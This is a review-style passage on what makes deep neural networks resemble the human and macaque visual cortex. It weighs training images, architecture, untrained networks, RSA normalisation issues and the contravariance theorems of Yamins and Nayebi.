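ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories are an odd sample of human experience, with 120 for dog breeds and none for people. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) asked whether training on a more representative collection would produce a more brain-like network. They built EcoSet from 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. They chose categories whose names are common in film and television subtitles and rated as concrete by people, including "man", "woman" and "child".

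Researchers trained two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and vNet, on EcoSet and on ImageNet, with ten copies of each from different starting weights. vNet has ten layers whose units respond to progressively larger patches of the image, matching the increase across areas of the human ventral stream. Using representational similarity analysis (RSA) without any fitting, they compared the networks with fMRI responses to 1,200 natural scenes in five people and to 92 isolated objects in fifteen.

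EcoSet training improved the match to higher visual cortex in both architectures and both sets of recordings. For the natural scenes, AlexNet's last layers explained up to 13 percentage points more of the explainable variance, and vNet's up to 17 more. For the isolated objects, the gains were up to 12 points for AlexNet and 9 for vNet. The advantage remained when the team trimmed both image collections to the same number of categories and pictures, so it didn't come from the amount of data. Early visual areas showed no consistent difference. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest.

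Most of the improvement was for people and animals, though living things make up only 19% of EcoSet and 39% of ImageNet. The team suggests that the network benefits from better-chosen categories and everyday names, such as "dog" instead of a breed. If so, the experiment changed the training objective along with the pictures, because a network that learns to name objects learns whatever distinctions its labels make. Mehta and Bonner showed that networks trained on the same photographs with coarser labels can resemble the brain as well as or better than networks trained with the usual 1,000, as measured by RSA, so part of EcoSet's advantage may come from its labels. The advantage for animals also has limits. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared how AlexNet represented animals and animal-like objects after training on each collection,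 and the two sets of dissimilarities were strikingly similar.

### Satellite and microscope images

A harder test is to train networks on pictures unlike anything that people normally see. Raugel and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer. They trained eight versions from scratch. Five ranged in size from 21 million to 7 billion weights and learned from 1.7 billion "human-centric" images, which came from the web, street views and ImageNet. The other three had the same design, with 300 million weights, and the same training settings. They differed only in the pictures, 10 million for each network:

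- human-centred photographs, drawn at random from the larger collection;
- satellite images of the ground, at 0.6 metres to the pixel;
- fluorescence microscope images of cells, with separate channels for structures such as the nucleus.

The team gave each network three scores. The encoding score is linear predictivity, averaged over voxels or sensors. The other two measure whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's processing, in space and in time:

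$$\text{spatial}=\mathrm{corr}_v\big(d_v,\;k^*_v\big),\qquad \text{temporal}=\mathrm{corr}_k\big(k,\;T_k\big)$$

In the spatial score, $d_v$ is the distance from V1 to brain location $v$, and $k^*_v$ is the depth of the layer that best predicts the fMRI response at $v$. In the temporal score, $T_k$ is the time after the image appears at which layer $k$ best predicts the MEG signal. Both scores are high if early layers match early stages of processing and deep layers match later ones.

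After full training, the 7-billion-weight network had a temporal score of 0.96, meaning that deeper layers matched later brain activity in almost perfect order. The spatial score was about 0.4 and is less secure, because distance from V1 is only a rough guide to an area's place in the hierarchy. When the team replaced distance with a published map that orders the cortex from sensory to more abstract areas, the score was only 0.13.

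Training on any of the three kinds of image raised all three scores above those of the untrained network. The human-centred photographs raised them most in every brain region the team studied, from V1 to Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex.

The improvement from satellite and cell images suggests that part of the resemblance depends on properties that very different pictures share. Raugel and colleagues think these common low-level statistics are enough to start forming the representations found in early visual areas. But some of what the DINOv3 networks learned from cells may instead have made up for a weakness of their architecture. Gokce and Schrimpf found that untrained transformers align poorly with the brain, and a transformer may learn from almost any pictures to combine neighbouring patches, which a convolutional network does from the start. Mehta and Bonner's convolutional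 networks gained little in early visual cortex from any training. Gokce and Schrimpf's results with handwritten digits show, however, that not every kind of picture helps.

The extra benefit of human-centred photographs is harder to interpret, because it could come from their typical colours and textures or from the objects and scenes they show. The benefit also appeared in V1, whereas it should be concentrated in higher visual areas if only the objects and scenes mattered. The microscope images differ from photographs even in what their colour channels represent, so low-level differences probably account for some of the gap.

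The human-centred network may also have scored best because the test pictures suited it. People in both sets of recordings looked at everyday photographs, which are much more like that network's training images than like satellite images or cells. The team acknowledges this and proposes recording from people while they look at controlled images of other kinds. If a satellite-trained network best predicted responses to satellite images, the human-centred network's advantage would more likely come from the similarity between its training and test images. If the human-centred network still predicted those responses best, its advantage would more plausibly reflect the visual experience that shaped the brain.

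The result also rests on one family of networks, all transformers with the same objective, and on one trained network for each kind of image. Random starting weights could account for part of any gap between them. A later version of the paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026), adds seven other networks, including convolutional ones and others that learned from labels or captions. Trained versions scored higher than untrained ones, and their scores were more alike. But the team compared these networks only before and after training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect of image type extends beyond DINOv3.

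### Size, training length and the order of the brain areas

The same experiments allow a comparison between the effects of images and of network size, which was the only aspect of architecture that the team varied. Larger networks predicted brain activity better, but only slightly:

| DINOv3 version | Weights | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
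| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Giant has about fifty times as many weights as Small and scores 0.011 higher. Most of the gain was in higher areas, such as the prefrontal cortex, rather than in V1 or V2.

Training raised the 7-billion-weight network's encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages are probably not on quite the same scale as those in the table, since they would otherwise place the largest network below the smallest. But the threefold rise is far more than the gain from size in either case.

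The team measured how quickly each score rose by its half time, the point in training at which it reached half its final value. The encoding score reached that point after about 2% of training, or roughly 800 million images. That is fewer than the 1.7 billion in the collection, so longer training also meant more new images. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit came from a larger collection or from more training on the same one.

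The network came to match brain areas in a regular order, with V1 and V2 early and prefrontal areas last. Across the 15 regions examined, half time, a measure of how long the match took to develop, correlated with distance from V1 at 0.91. In the MEG data, the network also came to match the brain's early responses to an image sooner than its late ones.

Half times were longer in areas that expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and in those with a thicker cortex (0.77). They were shorter in areas with more myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85). These correlations are not fully independent, because thickness, myelin and expansion tend to change together from sensory areas to the association cortex. Raugel and colleagues suggest that networks may offer a model of how the visual system matures. But all the recordings came from adults, so the study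 can't show that children's brains acquire these representations in the same order.

Some changes of training images may matter more than others because networks need little training to match early visual areas. If so, many kinds of picture should be enough for those areas, and differences between image collections should show up mainly further along the ventral stream. EcoSet's advantage followed that pattern, but the human-centred advantage in V1 did not.

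### Video from children's head cameras

None of these collections is much like the input a brain learns from. Children see a few places and people over and over, often blurred or partly hidden, and nobody selects the views for them. Researchers have approximated this input with SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 31 months.

Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, reported that contrastive networks developed brain-like representations even from such noisy and limited video. Konkle and Alvarez describe the result as weaker than with ordinary training images but generally maintained. Konkle and Alvarez also tested an existing network trained on the same video, and it matched the responses of higher areas to inanimate objects no better than the other networks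 did. More realistic experience therefore did not improve the match, at least for a network that made little use of how the video changed over time.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on video from one child or from all three, and measured recognition and segmentation but not brain alignment. The networks performed at about 65% to 70% of the level of a network trained on ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network. They were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet network. A child's video therefore contains enough information to learn a good deal about objects, but this doesn't show that the networks resemble the brain, because recognition and brain alignment don't always improve together.

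The results may also depend on whose brains the networks are compared with. *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with fMRI from 101 awake two-month-olds and 17 adults who looked at the same 36 pictures. One network was CLIP, and the other had learned to match 600,000 frames of one child's head-camera video with transcribed speech. Under RSA, the network trained on the child's video matched the infants' higher visual cortex better, while CLIP matched the adults' better.

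The result fits the idea that a network resembles a brain more when the two have had similar visual experience. But CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, more than 600 times as many as the network trained on head-camera video, so the two networks differed in how much they had learned as well as in what they saw. A network that has learned less might resemble an immature cortex for that reason alone. The head-camera video also began when the child was about six months old, so it shows what a child older than the babies in the scanner would see.

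Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used a more controlled design. They trained the same architectures on their usual video collections and on BabyView, 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. One architecture was V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict its own internal responses to hidden parts of a video. The other was the team's own Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which sees one frame and a tenth of the next and has to fill in the remaining pixels. The table shows how much linear predictivity changed, in per cent, when the children's video replaced the usual training set:

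| Brain area | V-JEPA 2 | ZWM, 170 million weights | ZWM, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human V1 | −3.4 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| Human V4 | −12.9 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Human high-level ventral areas | −16.2 | −4.1 | −1.9 |
| Macaque V4 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Macaque IT | −5.8 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average over all higher areas | −10.4 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

V-JEPA 2 lost more at each step from V1 to the high-level areas, as one would expect if early areas can be matched with almost any input. ZWM lost little in any area. Its match with V1 developed sooner than its match with higher areas. Raugel and colleagues found the same order with a different objective and still photographs.

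The children's video was less varied than the video it replaced and, for some networks, there was also less of it, so the drops in alignment combine the effects of content and quantity. But the same change of video reduced alignment about five times as much in one kind of network as in the other. The effect of training images evidently depends on what a network is learning to do with them. This difference would be unexpected if natural images explained alignment and the training objective were only a detail.

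The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. A score of 1 marks the noise ceiling, and many of the human scores were above it, which shows that the estimated ceilings were imprecise. V-JEPA 2's average over the higher areas fell from 1.07 to 0.96, so much of its loss was in a range where the noise correction is unreliable. In the macaque recordings, where every score was below 1, V-JEPA 2 lost 5.8% in IT, while both ZWM networks changed by less than 1%. The training objective still seems to affect how much a network depends on a rich set of images, but the effect is probably smaller than it appears in the human recordings.

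## What untrained networks show

An untrained network has no training objective and has not learned from any images, so any resemblance to the brain seems to come from its architecture. For some architectures the resemblance is slight. The untrained DINOv3 transformer, for example, predicted brain responses only about a third as well as the trained one. Some untrained convolutional networks do much better, and researchers disagree about what that means.

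### Wide convolutional networks with random weights

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) make a case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They compared convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks (in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer). They left the weights random and progressively widened the last layer to test whether its responses would better predict activity in the visual cortex.

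The convolutional networks compressed space through pooling, which replaces the responses at neighbouring positions with their average or maximum, and expanded the number of channels. For example, a layer with 64 channels at each of 56 × 56 positions has 200,704 units, and so does a layer with 4,096 channels at each of 7 × 7 positions. The second layer holds much less information about where things are but can hold much more about what is there.

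The researchers tested the networks on recordings from V4 and IT in macaques and on fMRI responses from people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the best convolutional networks resembled the brain almost as closely as classic networks trained on photographs. Widening the last layer helped the convolutional networks but did little for the transformers and the fully connected networks. It stopped helping the convolutional networks when the researchers scrambled the pixels of the pictures or removed the ReLU, the function that sets a unit's negative values to zero.

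The network was untrained, but the comparison still used brain data, because the team fitted a regression for every recording site or voxel. Elmoznino and Bonner's results suggest that a wider layer may score higher because it gives the regression more features to fit with. But width alone can't explain the result, because the other architectures could also have benefited from it and gained little. Convolution must supply features that are more useful to the regression.

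This doesn't show that an untrained network arranges its responses as the brain does. When Storrs and colleagues compared networks with human IT using RSA, the untrained networks matched less well than the trained ones, and reweighting widened the gap. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a journal commentary on the Kazemian study, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude more cautiously that structure alone can help explain the alignment.

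### Why random convolution works

Convolution builds in assumptions about images. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes local connections, shared weights and a hierarchy of layers as built-in knowledge of the spatial structure of natural images. Local connections suit images because nearby pixels tend to belong to the same thing, and shared weights do because an edge can appear anywhere.

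A simplified network with one layer shows how this can help even when the weights are random. Let $x_p$ be the small patch of image $I$ at position $p$, and let $w_c$ be the random filter of channel $c$. The channel applies its filter at all $P$ positions, sets negative values to zero and averages the results:

$$f_c(I)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\max(0,\;w_c\cdot x_p)$$

To compare two images, multiply their responses in each channel and average over the $C$ channels. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve with a variance of 1, the average settles on a fixed value as the number of channels grows:

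$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}f_c(I)\,f_c(I')\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}k(x_p,x'_q)$$

$$k(x,y)=\frac{\|x\|\,\|y\|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big]$$

Here θ is the angle between two patches, treated as lists of pixel values. For patches of length 1, $k$ is 0.5 if they are identical, about 0.16 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposites. The formula no longer contains the random weights. A very wide random layer in effect compares every patch of one picture with every patch of the other, so two pictures count as similar if they contain similar patches, wherever those patches are.

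The ReLU matters because without it, $k(x,y)$ is just the product $x\cdot y$, and the double sum reduces to comparing the two pictures' average patches. The layer would then capture little more than overall colour and brightness, however many channels it had.

A fully connected layer treats the whole picture as a single patch. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, almost every pixel changes, and the layer responds to the two pictures as if they were unrelated. An untrained transformer probably has a milder version of this problem, because it usually cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, far larger than a typical convolutional filter, and its random weights don't favour combining neighbouring patches.

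Convolution alone isn't enough, though, since the untrained ConvNeXts in Gokce and Schrimpf's study started as low as the transformers. The activation function and pooling may also matter, judging by Farahat's (2025) doctoral thesis on convolutional networks. According to an abstract of the same work, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, random networks predicted V1 in humans and monkeys much better with ReLU and either average or maximum pooling than with other activation functions. ConvNeXts replace ReLU with a smoother function and use little pooling, which might explain their poor start, but nobody has shown that it does.

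### Training matters more in later areas

Farahat reports that random networks predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. In V1, they did as well as their trained counterparts, and a network's complexity, which depends on its activation functions and pooling, strongly predicted its score. Complexity predicted scores much less well in the higher areas associated with object recognition.

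The same split had appeared a decade earlier. In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded fMRI and MEG from 15 people as they looked at 118 photographs of objects. They used RSA to compare the recordings with five versions of an eight-layer convolutional network. One was trained to name 683 kinds of object, one to name scenes, one to reproduce randomly assigned object labels, and one to reproduce random labels for images of noise. The fifth was untrained. The untrained network matched V1 better than the object-trained network did, but it matched IT and a parietal region of the dorsal stream less well.

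The trained and untrained networks also differed in how their layers matched the timing of brain activity in MEG recordings. In the object-trained network, deeper layers matched later activity, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's depth and the time of its best match. In the untrained network, deeper layers matched earlier activity, with a correlation of about −0.6. The networks trained on random labels showed no relationship between depth and timing. The order of the layers therefore doesn't reproduce the brain's order of processing until the network has learned something meaningful.

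The random-label networks also help separate the effect of learning to recognize objects from the effect of simply adjusting the weights. They matched V1 and IT less well than the object-trained network, even though one of them had been trained on real photographs. Training on arbitrary labels also gave a worse match to V1 than leaving the weights random.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, found the opposite for IT. They compared two versions of AlexNet, each untrained, trained with labels and trained without labels, and the untrained networks matched IT best under RSA. This is the strongest claim for architecture in a late area, but it comes from a workshop paper on one family of networks, and Storrs and colleagues found the reverse across nine architectures. Chen and Bonner also found that the dimensions shared by untrained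 networks were much less brain-like than those shared by trained networks.

A little training can be enough to improve a network's predictions of higher visual areas. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested an eleven-layer version of their compressing network, which combines fixed filters with principal components learned from photographs. After learning from 1,000 photographs without labels, it predicted fMRI responses in high-level ventral cortex much better than it did untrained. Training it on the labels of those photographs further improved the predictions from its later layers.

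The same study tested whether people could make sense of the features in the last layer. Participants saw 24 pictures that strongly activated or suppressed one channel and chose which of two other groups of pictures went with them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components learned in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components learned in every layer, from 10,000 photographs | 87% |
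| Trained on labels for the full ImageNet collection | 96% |

Even random filters group pictures in ways that people can sometimes recognise. But training only the last layer didn't help, so the improvement seems to depend on each layer learning from what the previous layer has learned.

### Choosing an architecture with brain data

Networks with random weights can score highly in late areas if researchers choose the architecture to suit the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the design of convolutional networks and keeps the designs that align best with the brain. The resulting networks had clear hierarchies and, with random weights, scored higher than pretrained classification networks under both regression and RSA. After training, the designs that best matched late ventral areas were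 competitive at classifying images.

These networks have learned nothing from photographs, but the brain recordings shaped their wiring. A search that tries enough designs can fit an architecture to the data much as training fits weights. Its success shows that a suitable architecture can do a great deal without learned weights, but not that architecture explains the resemblance in ordinary networks, which engineers designed without brain data.

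The 2014 search by Yamins and colleagues also left the weights random, but it selected networks for how well they recognised objects. Together, the two searches suggest that wiring can account for some of what people usually attribute to learning. It's therefore hard to clearly separate architecture from objective when someone has optimised the architecture.

### Does an untrained network really beat a trained one in V1?

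The result from Cichy and colleagues suggests that learning makes a network less like V1. A series of three papers from 2026 shows how fragile such a result can be. In the first, Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared four learning rules in a small convolutional network. Besides backpropagation, these were three rules that are more plausible for a brain:

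- feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random connections;
- predictive coding, in which each layer reduces its own prediction errors;
- spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a connection according to the order in which two neurons fire.

Each network learned from 8,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. Leutenegger then showed it 720 object photographs from the THINGS collection, at 224 × 224 pixels, and used RSA to compare its responses with the fMRI responses of three people. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) is a human brain area that responds strongly to objects. The bottom row gives the agreement between one person and the average of the other two.

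| Learning rule | Recognition accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 57% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 39% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Another person's brain | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The untrained network scored highest in V1, by a clear margin, and lowest in LOC, where the trained networks didn't differ reliably from one another. The IT data were too noisy to separate any of the five networks. All the scores are very low, which makes the comparison sensitive to details of the analysis.

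An untrained network's advantage can depend on the size of the input images. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the untrained network led the network trained with backpropagation by 0.030 in V1 at 224 pixels, but the lead disappeared at 32 pixels, the size used for training. A filter three pixels wide covers about 9% of the width of the smaller image and 1.3% of the larger one. The lead was just as large when Leutenegger shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so it came from the input size and not from the extra detail. In LOC, the network trained with backpropagation stayed ahead at every size.

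The third paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), overturned the V1 result by tracing the untrained networks' lead to how the analysis had normalised the fMRI data. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, and this shared profile can inflate the similarity that RSA measures between pictures. Suppose four voxels respond on average at 10, 20, 30 and 40. One picture produces 11, 19, 29 and 41, and another produces 9, 21, 31 and 39. The two patterns correlate at 0.98, but subtracting the averages leaves 1, −1, −1, 1 and −1, 1, 1, −1, which are exact opposites.

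When the shared profile remains in the data, the differences between pictures mostly reflect how strongly each one drives V1 as a whole. The untrained network's dissimilarities also depended heavily on the overall strength of its responses, so it matched V1 for a reason that had little to do with what V1 neurons encode. Removing the profile cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network was behind for all eight people under the standard normalisation but ahead for all eight when Leutenegger left the profile in.

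Linear predictivity avoids this problem because the regression fits a separate baseline for each voxel. By this measure, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in V1 in both collections. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with a coarse 4 × 4 grid of positions, the correlation was 0.395 for the network trained by backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained one, about 87% as high. But a simple list of local brightness and contrast values scored higher than both, at 0.417.

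That last comparison weakens the case for architecture in V1 more than the loss of the lead does. An untrained network may come close to a trained one there because both capture the picture's brightness and contrast, which almost any local filter would detect. A high V1 score may therefore be weak evidence that a network has the oriented edge detectors that Olshausen and Field explained. In an object-selective region of the same dataset, the brightness and contrast values did worse than both networks, and the trained network again beat the untrained one for all eight people.

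The three papers concern one small network, although the third also tested six standard architectures on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Trained versions of all six matched V1 better than untrained versions under the standard normalisation. Cichy and colleagues also compared response patterns by correlation, so a shared profile could have contributed to their V1 result, but Leutenegger didn't reanalyse their data. Farahat's finding that random networks match trained ones in V1 is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it comes from predicting responses, not from RSA.

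### Random filters still depend on the pictures

An untrained network's alignment score depends on the test images as well as the architecture, because the network still responds to natural photographs during the test. In the formula for a random convolutional layer, the similarity of two pictures depends entirely on the patches they contain, and the architecture determines how those patches are compared. The untrained score therefore can't be attributed to architecture alone, and the improvement after training doesn't capture the whole contribution of images and objective.

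Kazemian and colleagues' scrambling experiment also shows that convolution brings a network closer to the brain only when images have the local structure that convolution assumes. Scrambling keeps every pixel value but destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels, so a local filter no longer receives a piece of an edge or a texture. With scrambled images, adding channels to the same architecture no longer made it more similar to the brain.

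Engineers adopted local, shared filters because they work well on photographs. The brain's wiring may also reflect the statistics of natural scenes, because evolution can build knowledge of the environment into an animal before it learns anything. Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024), in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, argue that a network's spatial filters don't need to be learned. If fixed filters work because they suit natural images, their success is evidence that both architecture and image structure contribute to the network's resemblance to the brain.

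An untrained score also doesn't measure how much of a trained network's score comes from its architecture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convolutional network scores 0.40 untrained and 0.50 after training, while a transformer goes from 0.15 to 0.50. This doesn't mean that architecture explains 80% of the convolutional network's alignment, because the transformer reaches the same score from a much lower starting point. Gokce and Schrimpf found roughly this pattern when they trained hundreds of networks. A good architecture can provide some of what a less suitable one has to learn from images, so the contributions of architecture and training overlap and don't add up to a fixed total.

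## Hard tasks or shared images: why different networks agree

Networks with different architectures and objectives share some of their responses, and the shared responses tend to be the ones that match the brain. Chen and Bonner read this as evidence against explaining the match by architecture or training objective, because a feature that appears under almost any design can't depend much on one in particular. Defenders of the task account argue instead that recognising things is so difficult that only a few methods work, so any system that succeeds will resemble the others, including the brain.

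More examples of agreement won't show whether natural images or hard tasks produce it, since both explanations predict agreement. But if natural images produce it, it should fade when networks learn from unnatural ones. If hard tasks produce it, it should fade when the task becomes easy, even if the images stay the same.

### The contravariance principle

The argument from hard tasks rests on the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. If Sol stands for the set of systems that succeed at a task, this means

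$$\mathrm{Sol}(A)\subseteq\mathrm{Sol}(B)$$

A harder task can never have more solutions than an easier one. Cao and Yamins compare naming a thousand kinds of object in photographs with telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Almost any network can learn to separate the shapes, so two networks that succeed may have little in common. Far fewer can name the objects, and Cao and Yamins expect those few to be alike in the ways that matter for the task. They advise neuroscientists to start with difficult, realistic tasks, because too many models that work unlike the brain can solve simplified ones.

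They admit that the principle is a tautology, but it is one only as a claim about the number of solutions. The more useful claim, that the remaining solutions are similar, doesn't follow. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and only 1 and 10 also solve a harder task. The number of solutions falls from ten to two, but the average distance between two solutions rises from 3.7 to 9. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises the same objection about how the brain controls movement, where a few very different sets of motor commands leave more freedom than many nearly identical ones.

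The definition also ranks only some pairs of tasks by difficulty. Being able to name objects doesn't ensure that a network can estimate distances, or the reverse, so neither task counts as harder. Many of the objectives in this debate can't be ranked against each other either.

Where tasks can be ranked by difficulty, the evidence that harder tasks make networks more brain-like is mixed. Naming a thousand kinds of object is roughly a harder version of sorting photographs into Mehta and Bonner's eight handmade classes, yet networks trained on the two tasks matched the human ventral stream equally well by RSA. One could argue that both tasks are hard because the network must handle a million varied photographs, but that attributes the difficulty to the images rather than the task.

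The same response could be made to Cao and Yamins's example, which changes the images as well as the task. They also count Olshausen and Field's sparse coding as their kind of explanation because it has an objective, while proponents of the natural-image account see the same model as its founding success. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a task.

### From a principle to a theorem

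Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks, A and B, whose layers take weighted sums and then apply a ReLU or a similar function. Let $z^A(x)$ be the list of sums in one layer of network A for input $x$, before the ReLU.

The two networks are *weakly aligned* at that layer if a fixed linear map, plus a constant, turns A's values into B's for every input in a shared set Ω, without merging any of A's directions:

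$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a\qquad\text{for all }x\in\Omega$$

This is linear predictivity with a perfect score. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A also corresponds to a single unit in B, apart from a change of scale.

Weak alignment doesn't normally imply strong alignment. Suppose A has two units with values $p$ and $q$, and B has two units with values $p+q$ and $p-q$. A linear map converts one pair into the other, but no unit in A corresponds to a unit in B. If $q$ stays at 1 while $p$ increases from −2 to 2, A's output after the ReLU has a kink, a sudden change of slope, at $p=0$, where its first unit switches on. B's output has kinks at $p=-1$ and $p=1$. A linear map can't move a kink or remove one without losing information, so the two networks will no longer be weakly aligned at the next layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their kinks must coincide, so their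 individual units must match.

The argument works only for units whose kinks affect the network's output. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis *used* if the inputs push its value both above and below zero and the next layer puts a nonzero weight on its output. If the value is always positive, the unit passes it through unchanged, and if it is always negative, the unit outputs zero, so the kink has no effect in either case.

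This gives them a measure of difficulty. For a given layer, $m$ is the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same general design can keep its error below a chosen limit. If A solves the task to that standard and its layer has $d$ units, the theorem guarantees

$$\mathrm{AxisAlign}(A,B)\;\geq\;\frac{m}{d}$$

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units that match distinct units in B.

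If a task requires at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80 of A's units have a partner in B and leaves the other 20 unconstrained. If an easier task requires only 10 units, the guarantee falls to 10%. It also falls if the network is larger than it needs to be. If the same 80-unit task is done by a layer of 1,000 units, only 8% of them must match. These fractions are minimums. If A uses 95 of its 100 units, all 95 must match.

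Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also derived a version with errors:

$$\mathrm{AxisAlign}^{\theta}(A,B)\;\geq\;\frac{m}{d}-\frac{\big(\|W\|\,\omega_1+\omega_2\big)^2}{\kappa^2\,d}$$

Here θ sets how exact a match has to be, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the typical errors of the linear maps at the two layers. $\|W\|$ is the size of B's weights between those layers, and κ is a constant that depends on θ and on the set of networks under study. For the layer with 80 required units, if $\|W\|$ is 2, $\omega_1$ is 0.5, $\omega_2$ is 1 and κ is 0.5, the errors lower the guarantee by 4/(0.25 × 100), or 0.16, from 80% to 64%. Doubling both errors lowers it by 0.64 instead, to 16%.

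Nobody has calculated κ for a real architecture, so the formula doesn't yet give numbers for actual networks. The errors in comparisons with brains are also large. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, alignment levelled off at less than half of the best possible score, and with errors that large the guarantee may well be useless.

### Zippering

The theorem shows that if two networks are already weakly aligned at neighbouring layers, their units must match, but it doesn't explain why the networks would be aligned at all. Yamins and Nayebi address this with a second result, which they call zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, and neither has redundant units, then in almost all cases they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer in the comparison.

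The proof works backwards through the layers. Each late layer is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer before. If two networks compute the same sums, and neither contains superfluous units, the earlier units must also be the same. The same reasoning then applies one layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi found key steps of this proof with ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and checked the final version themselves.

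Redundant units would break the argument because a network could contain whole blocks of them and still give the same answers as a network without them. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$ for any number $t$, so a pair of units can pass a value along unchanged. Requiring networks to be minimal rules out most of these cases. The rest occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it might favour these exceptions.

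The result has some experimental support. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of a network like AlexNet from different random weights and found that the copies were close to linearly aligned before each ReLU, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

With imperfect alignment at the late layer, the guarantee weakens at each step back:

$$\mathrm{AxisAlign}^{\theta}\;\geq\;1-\frac{e^2\prod L^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

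Here $e$ is the error at the late layer, and each $L$ is the factor by which an error can grow over one layer. With invented values of 100 units per layer, θ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and $L$ = 2 at every layer, the theorem guarantees 96% of the units one layer back, 36% three layers back and none four layers back. So the claim that agreement is mathematically inevitable is much better supported for perfect alignment than for the approximate alignment found in experiments.

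### How much the assumptions carry

Both results concern two solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi contrast their work with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns networks that learn different tasks about one world. Two networks that name the same thousand categories accurately give similar final answers, so it is reasonable to assume that their outputs are aligned. A network that solves jigsaw puzzles and one that names objects have no such common output. The theorems therefore don't cover the finding that was hardest for the task account to explain, the agreement between networks with different objectives. To extend them, a defender would have to show that these objectives all make the same hard demands on the layers being compared.

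The networks must also have a similar layered form. Yamins and Nayebi can allow for different depths by matching a layer to a group of nearby layers. They extend the argument to transformers, but not to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one block to the next. The argument is harder to apply to brains, because they have many backward and sideways connections and nobody has established what their final common output would be.

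Minimality may be the most demanding assumption. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed what can happen without it in two-layer linear networks, whose output is $W_2W_1x$. Any invertible matrix $Q$ can be inserted between the layers without changing the output, because $W_2Q^{-1}$ and $QW_1$ have the same product as the original weights. In one demonstration, they chose weights so that the hidden responses, when plotted, traced the outline of an elephant, and the network still performed its task perfectly. Across pairs of networks, linear predictivity depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

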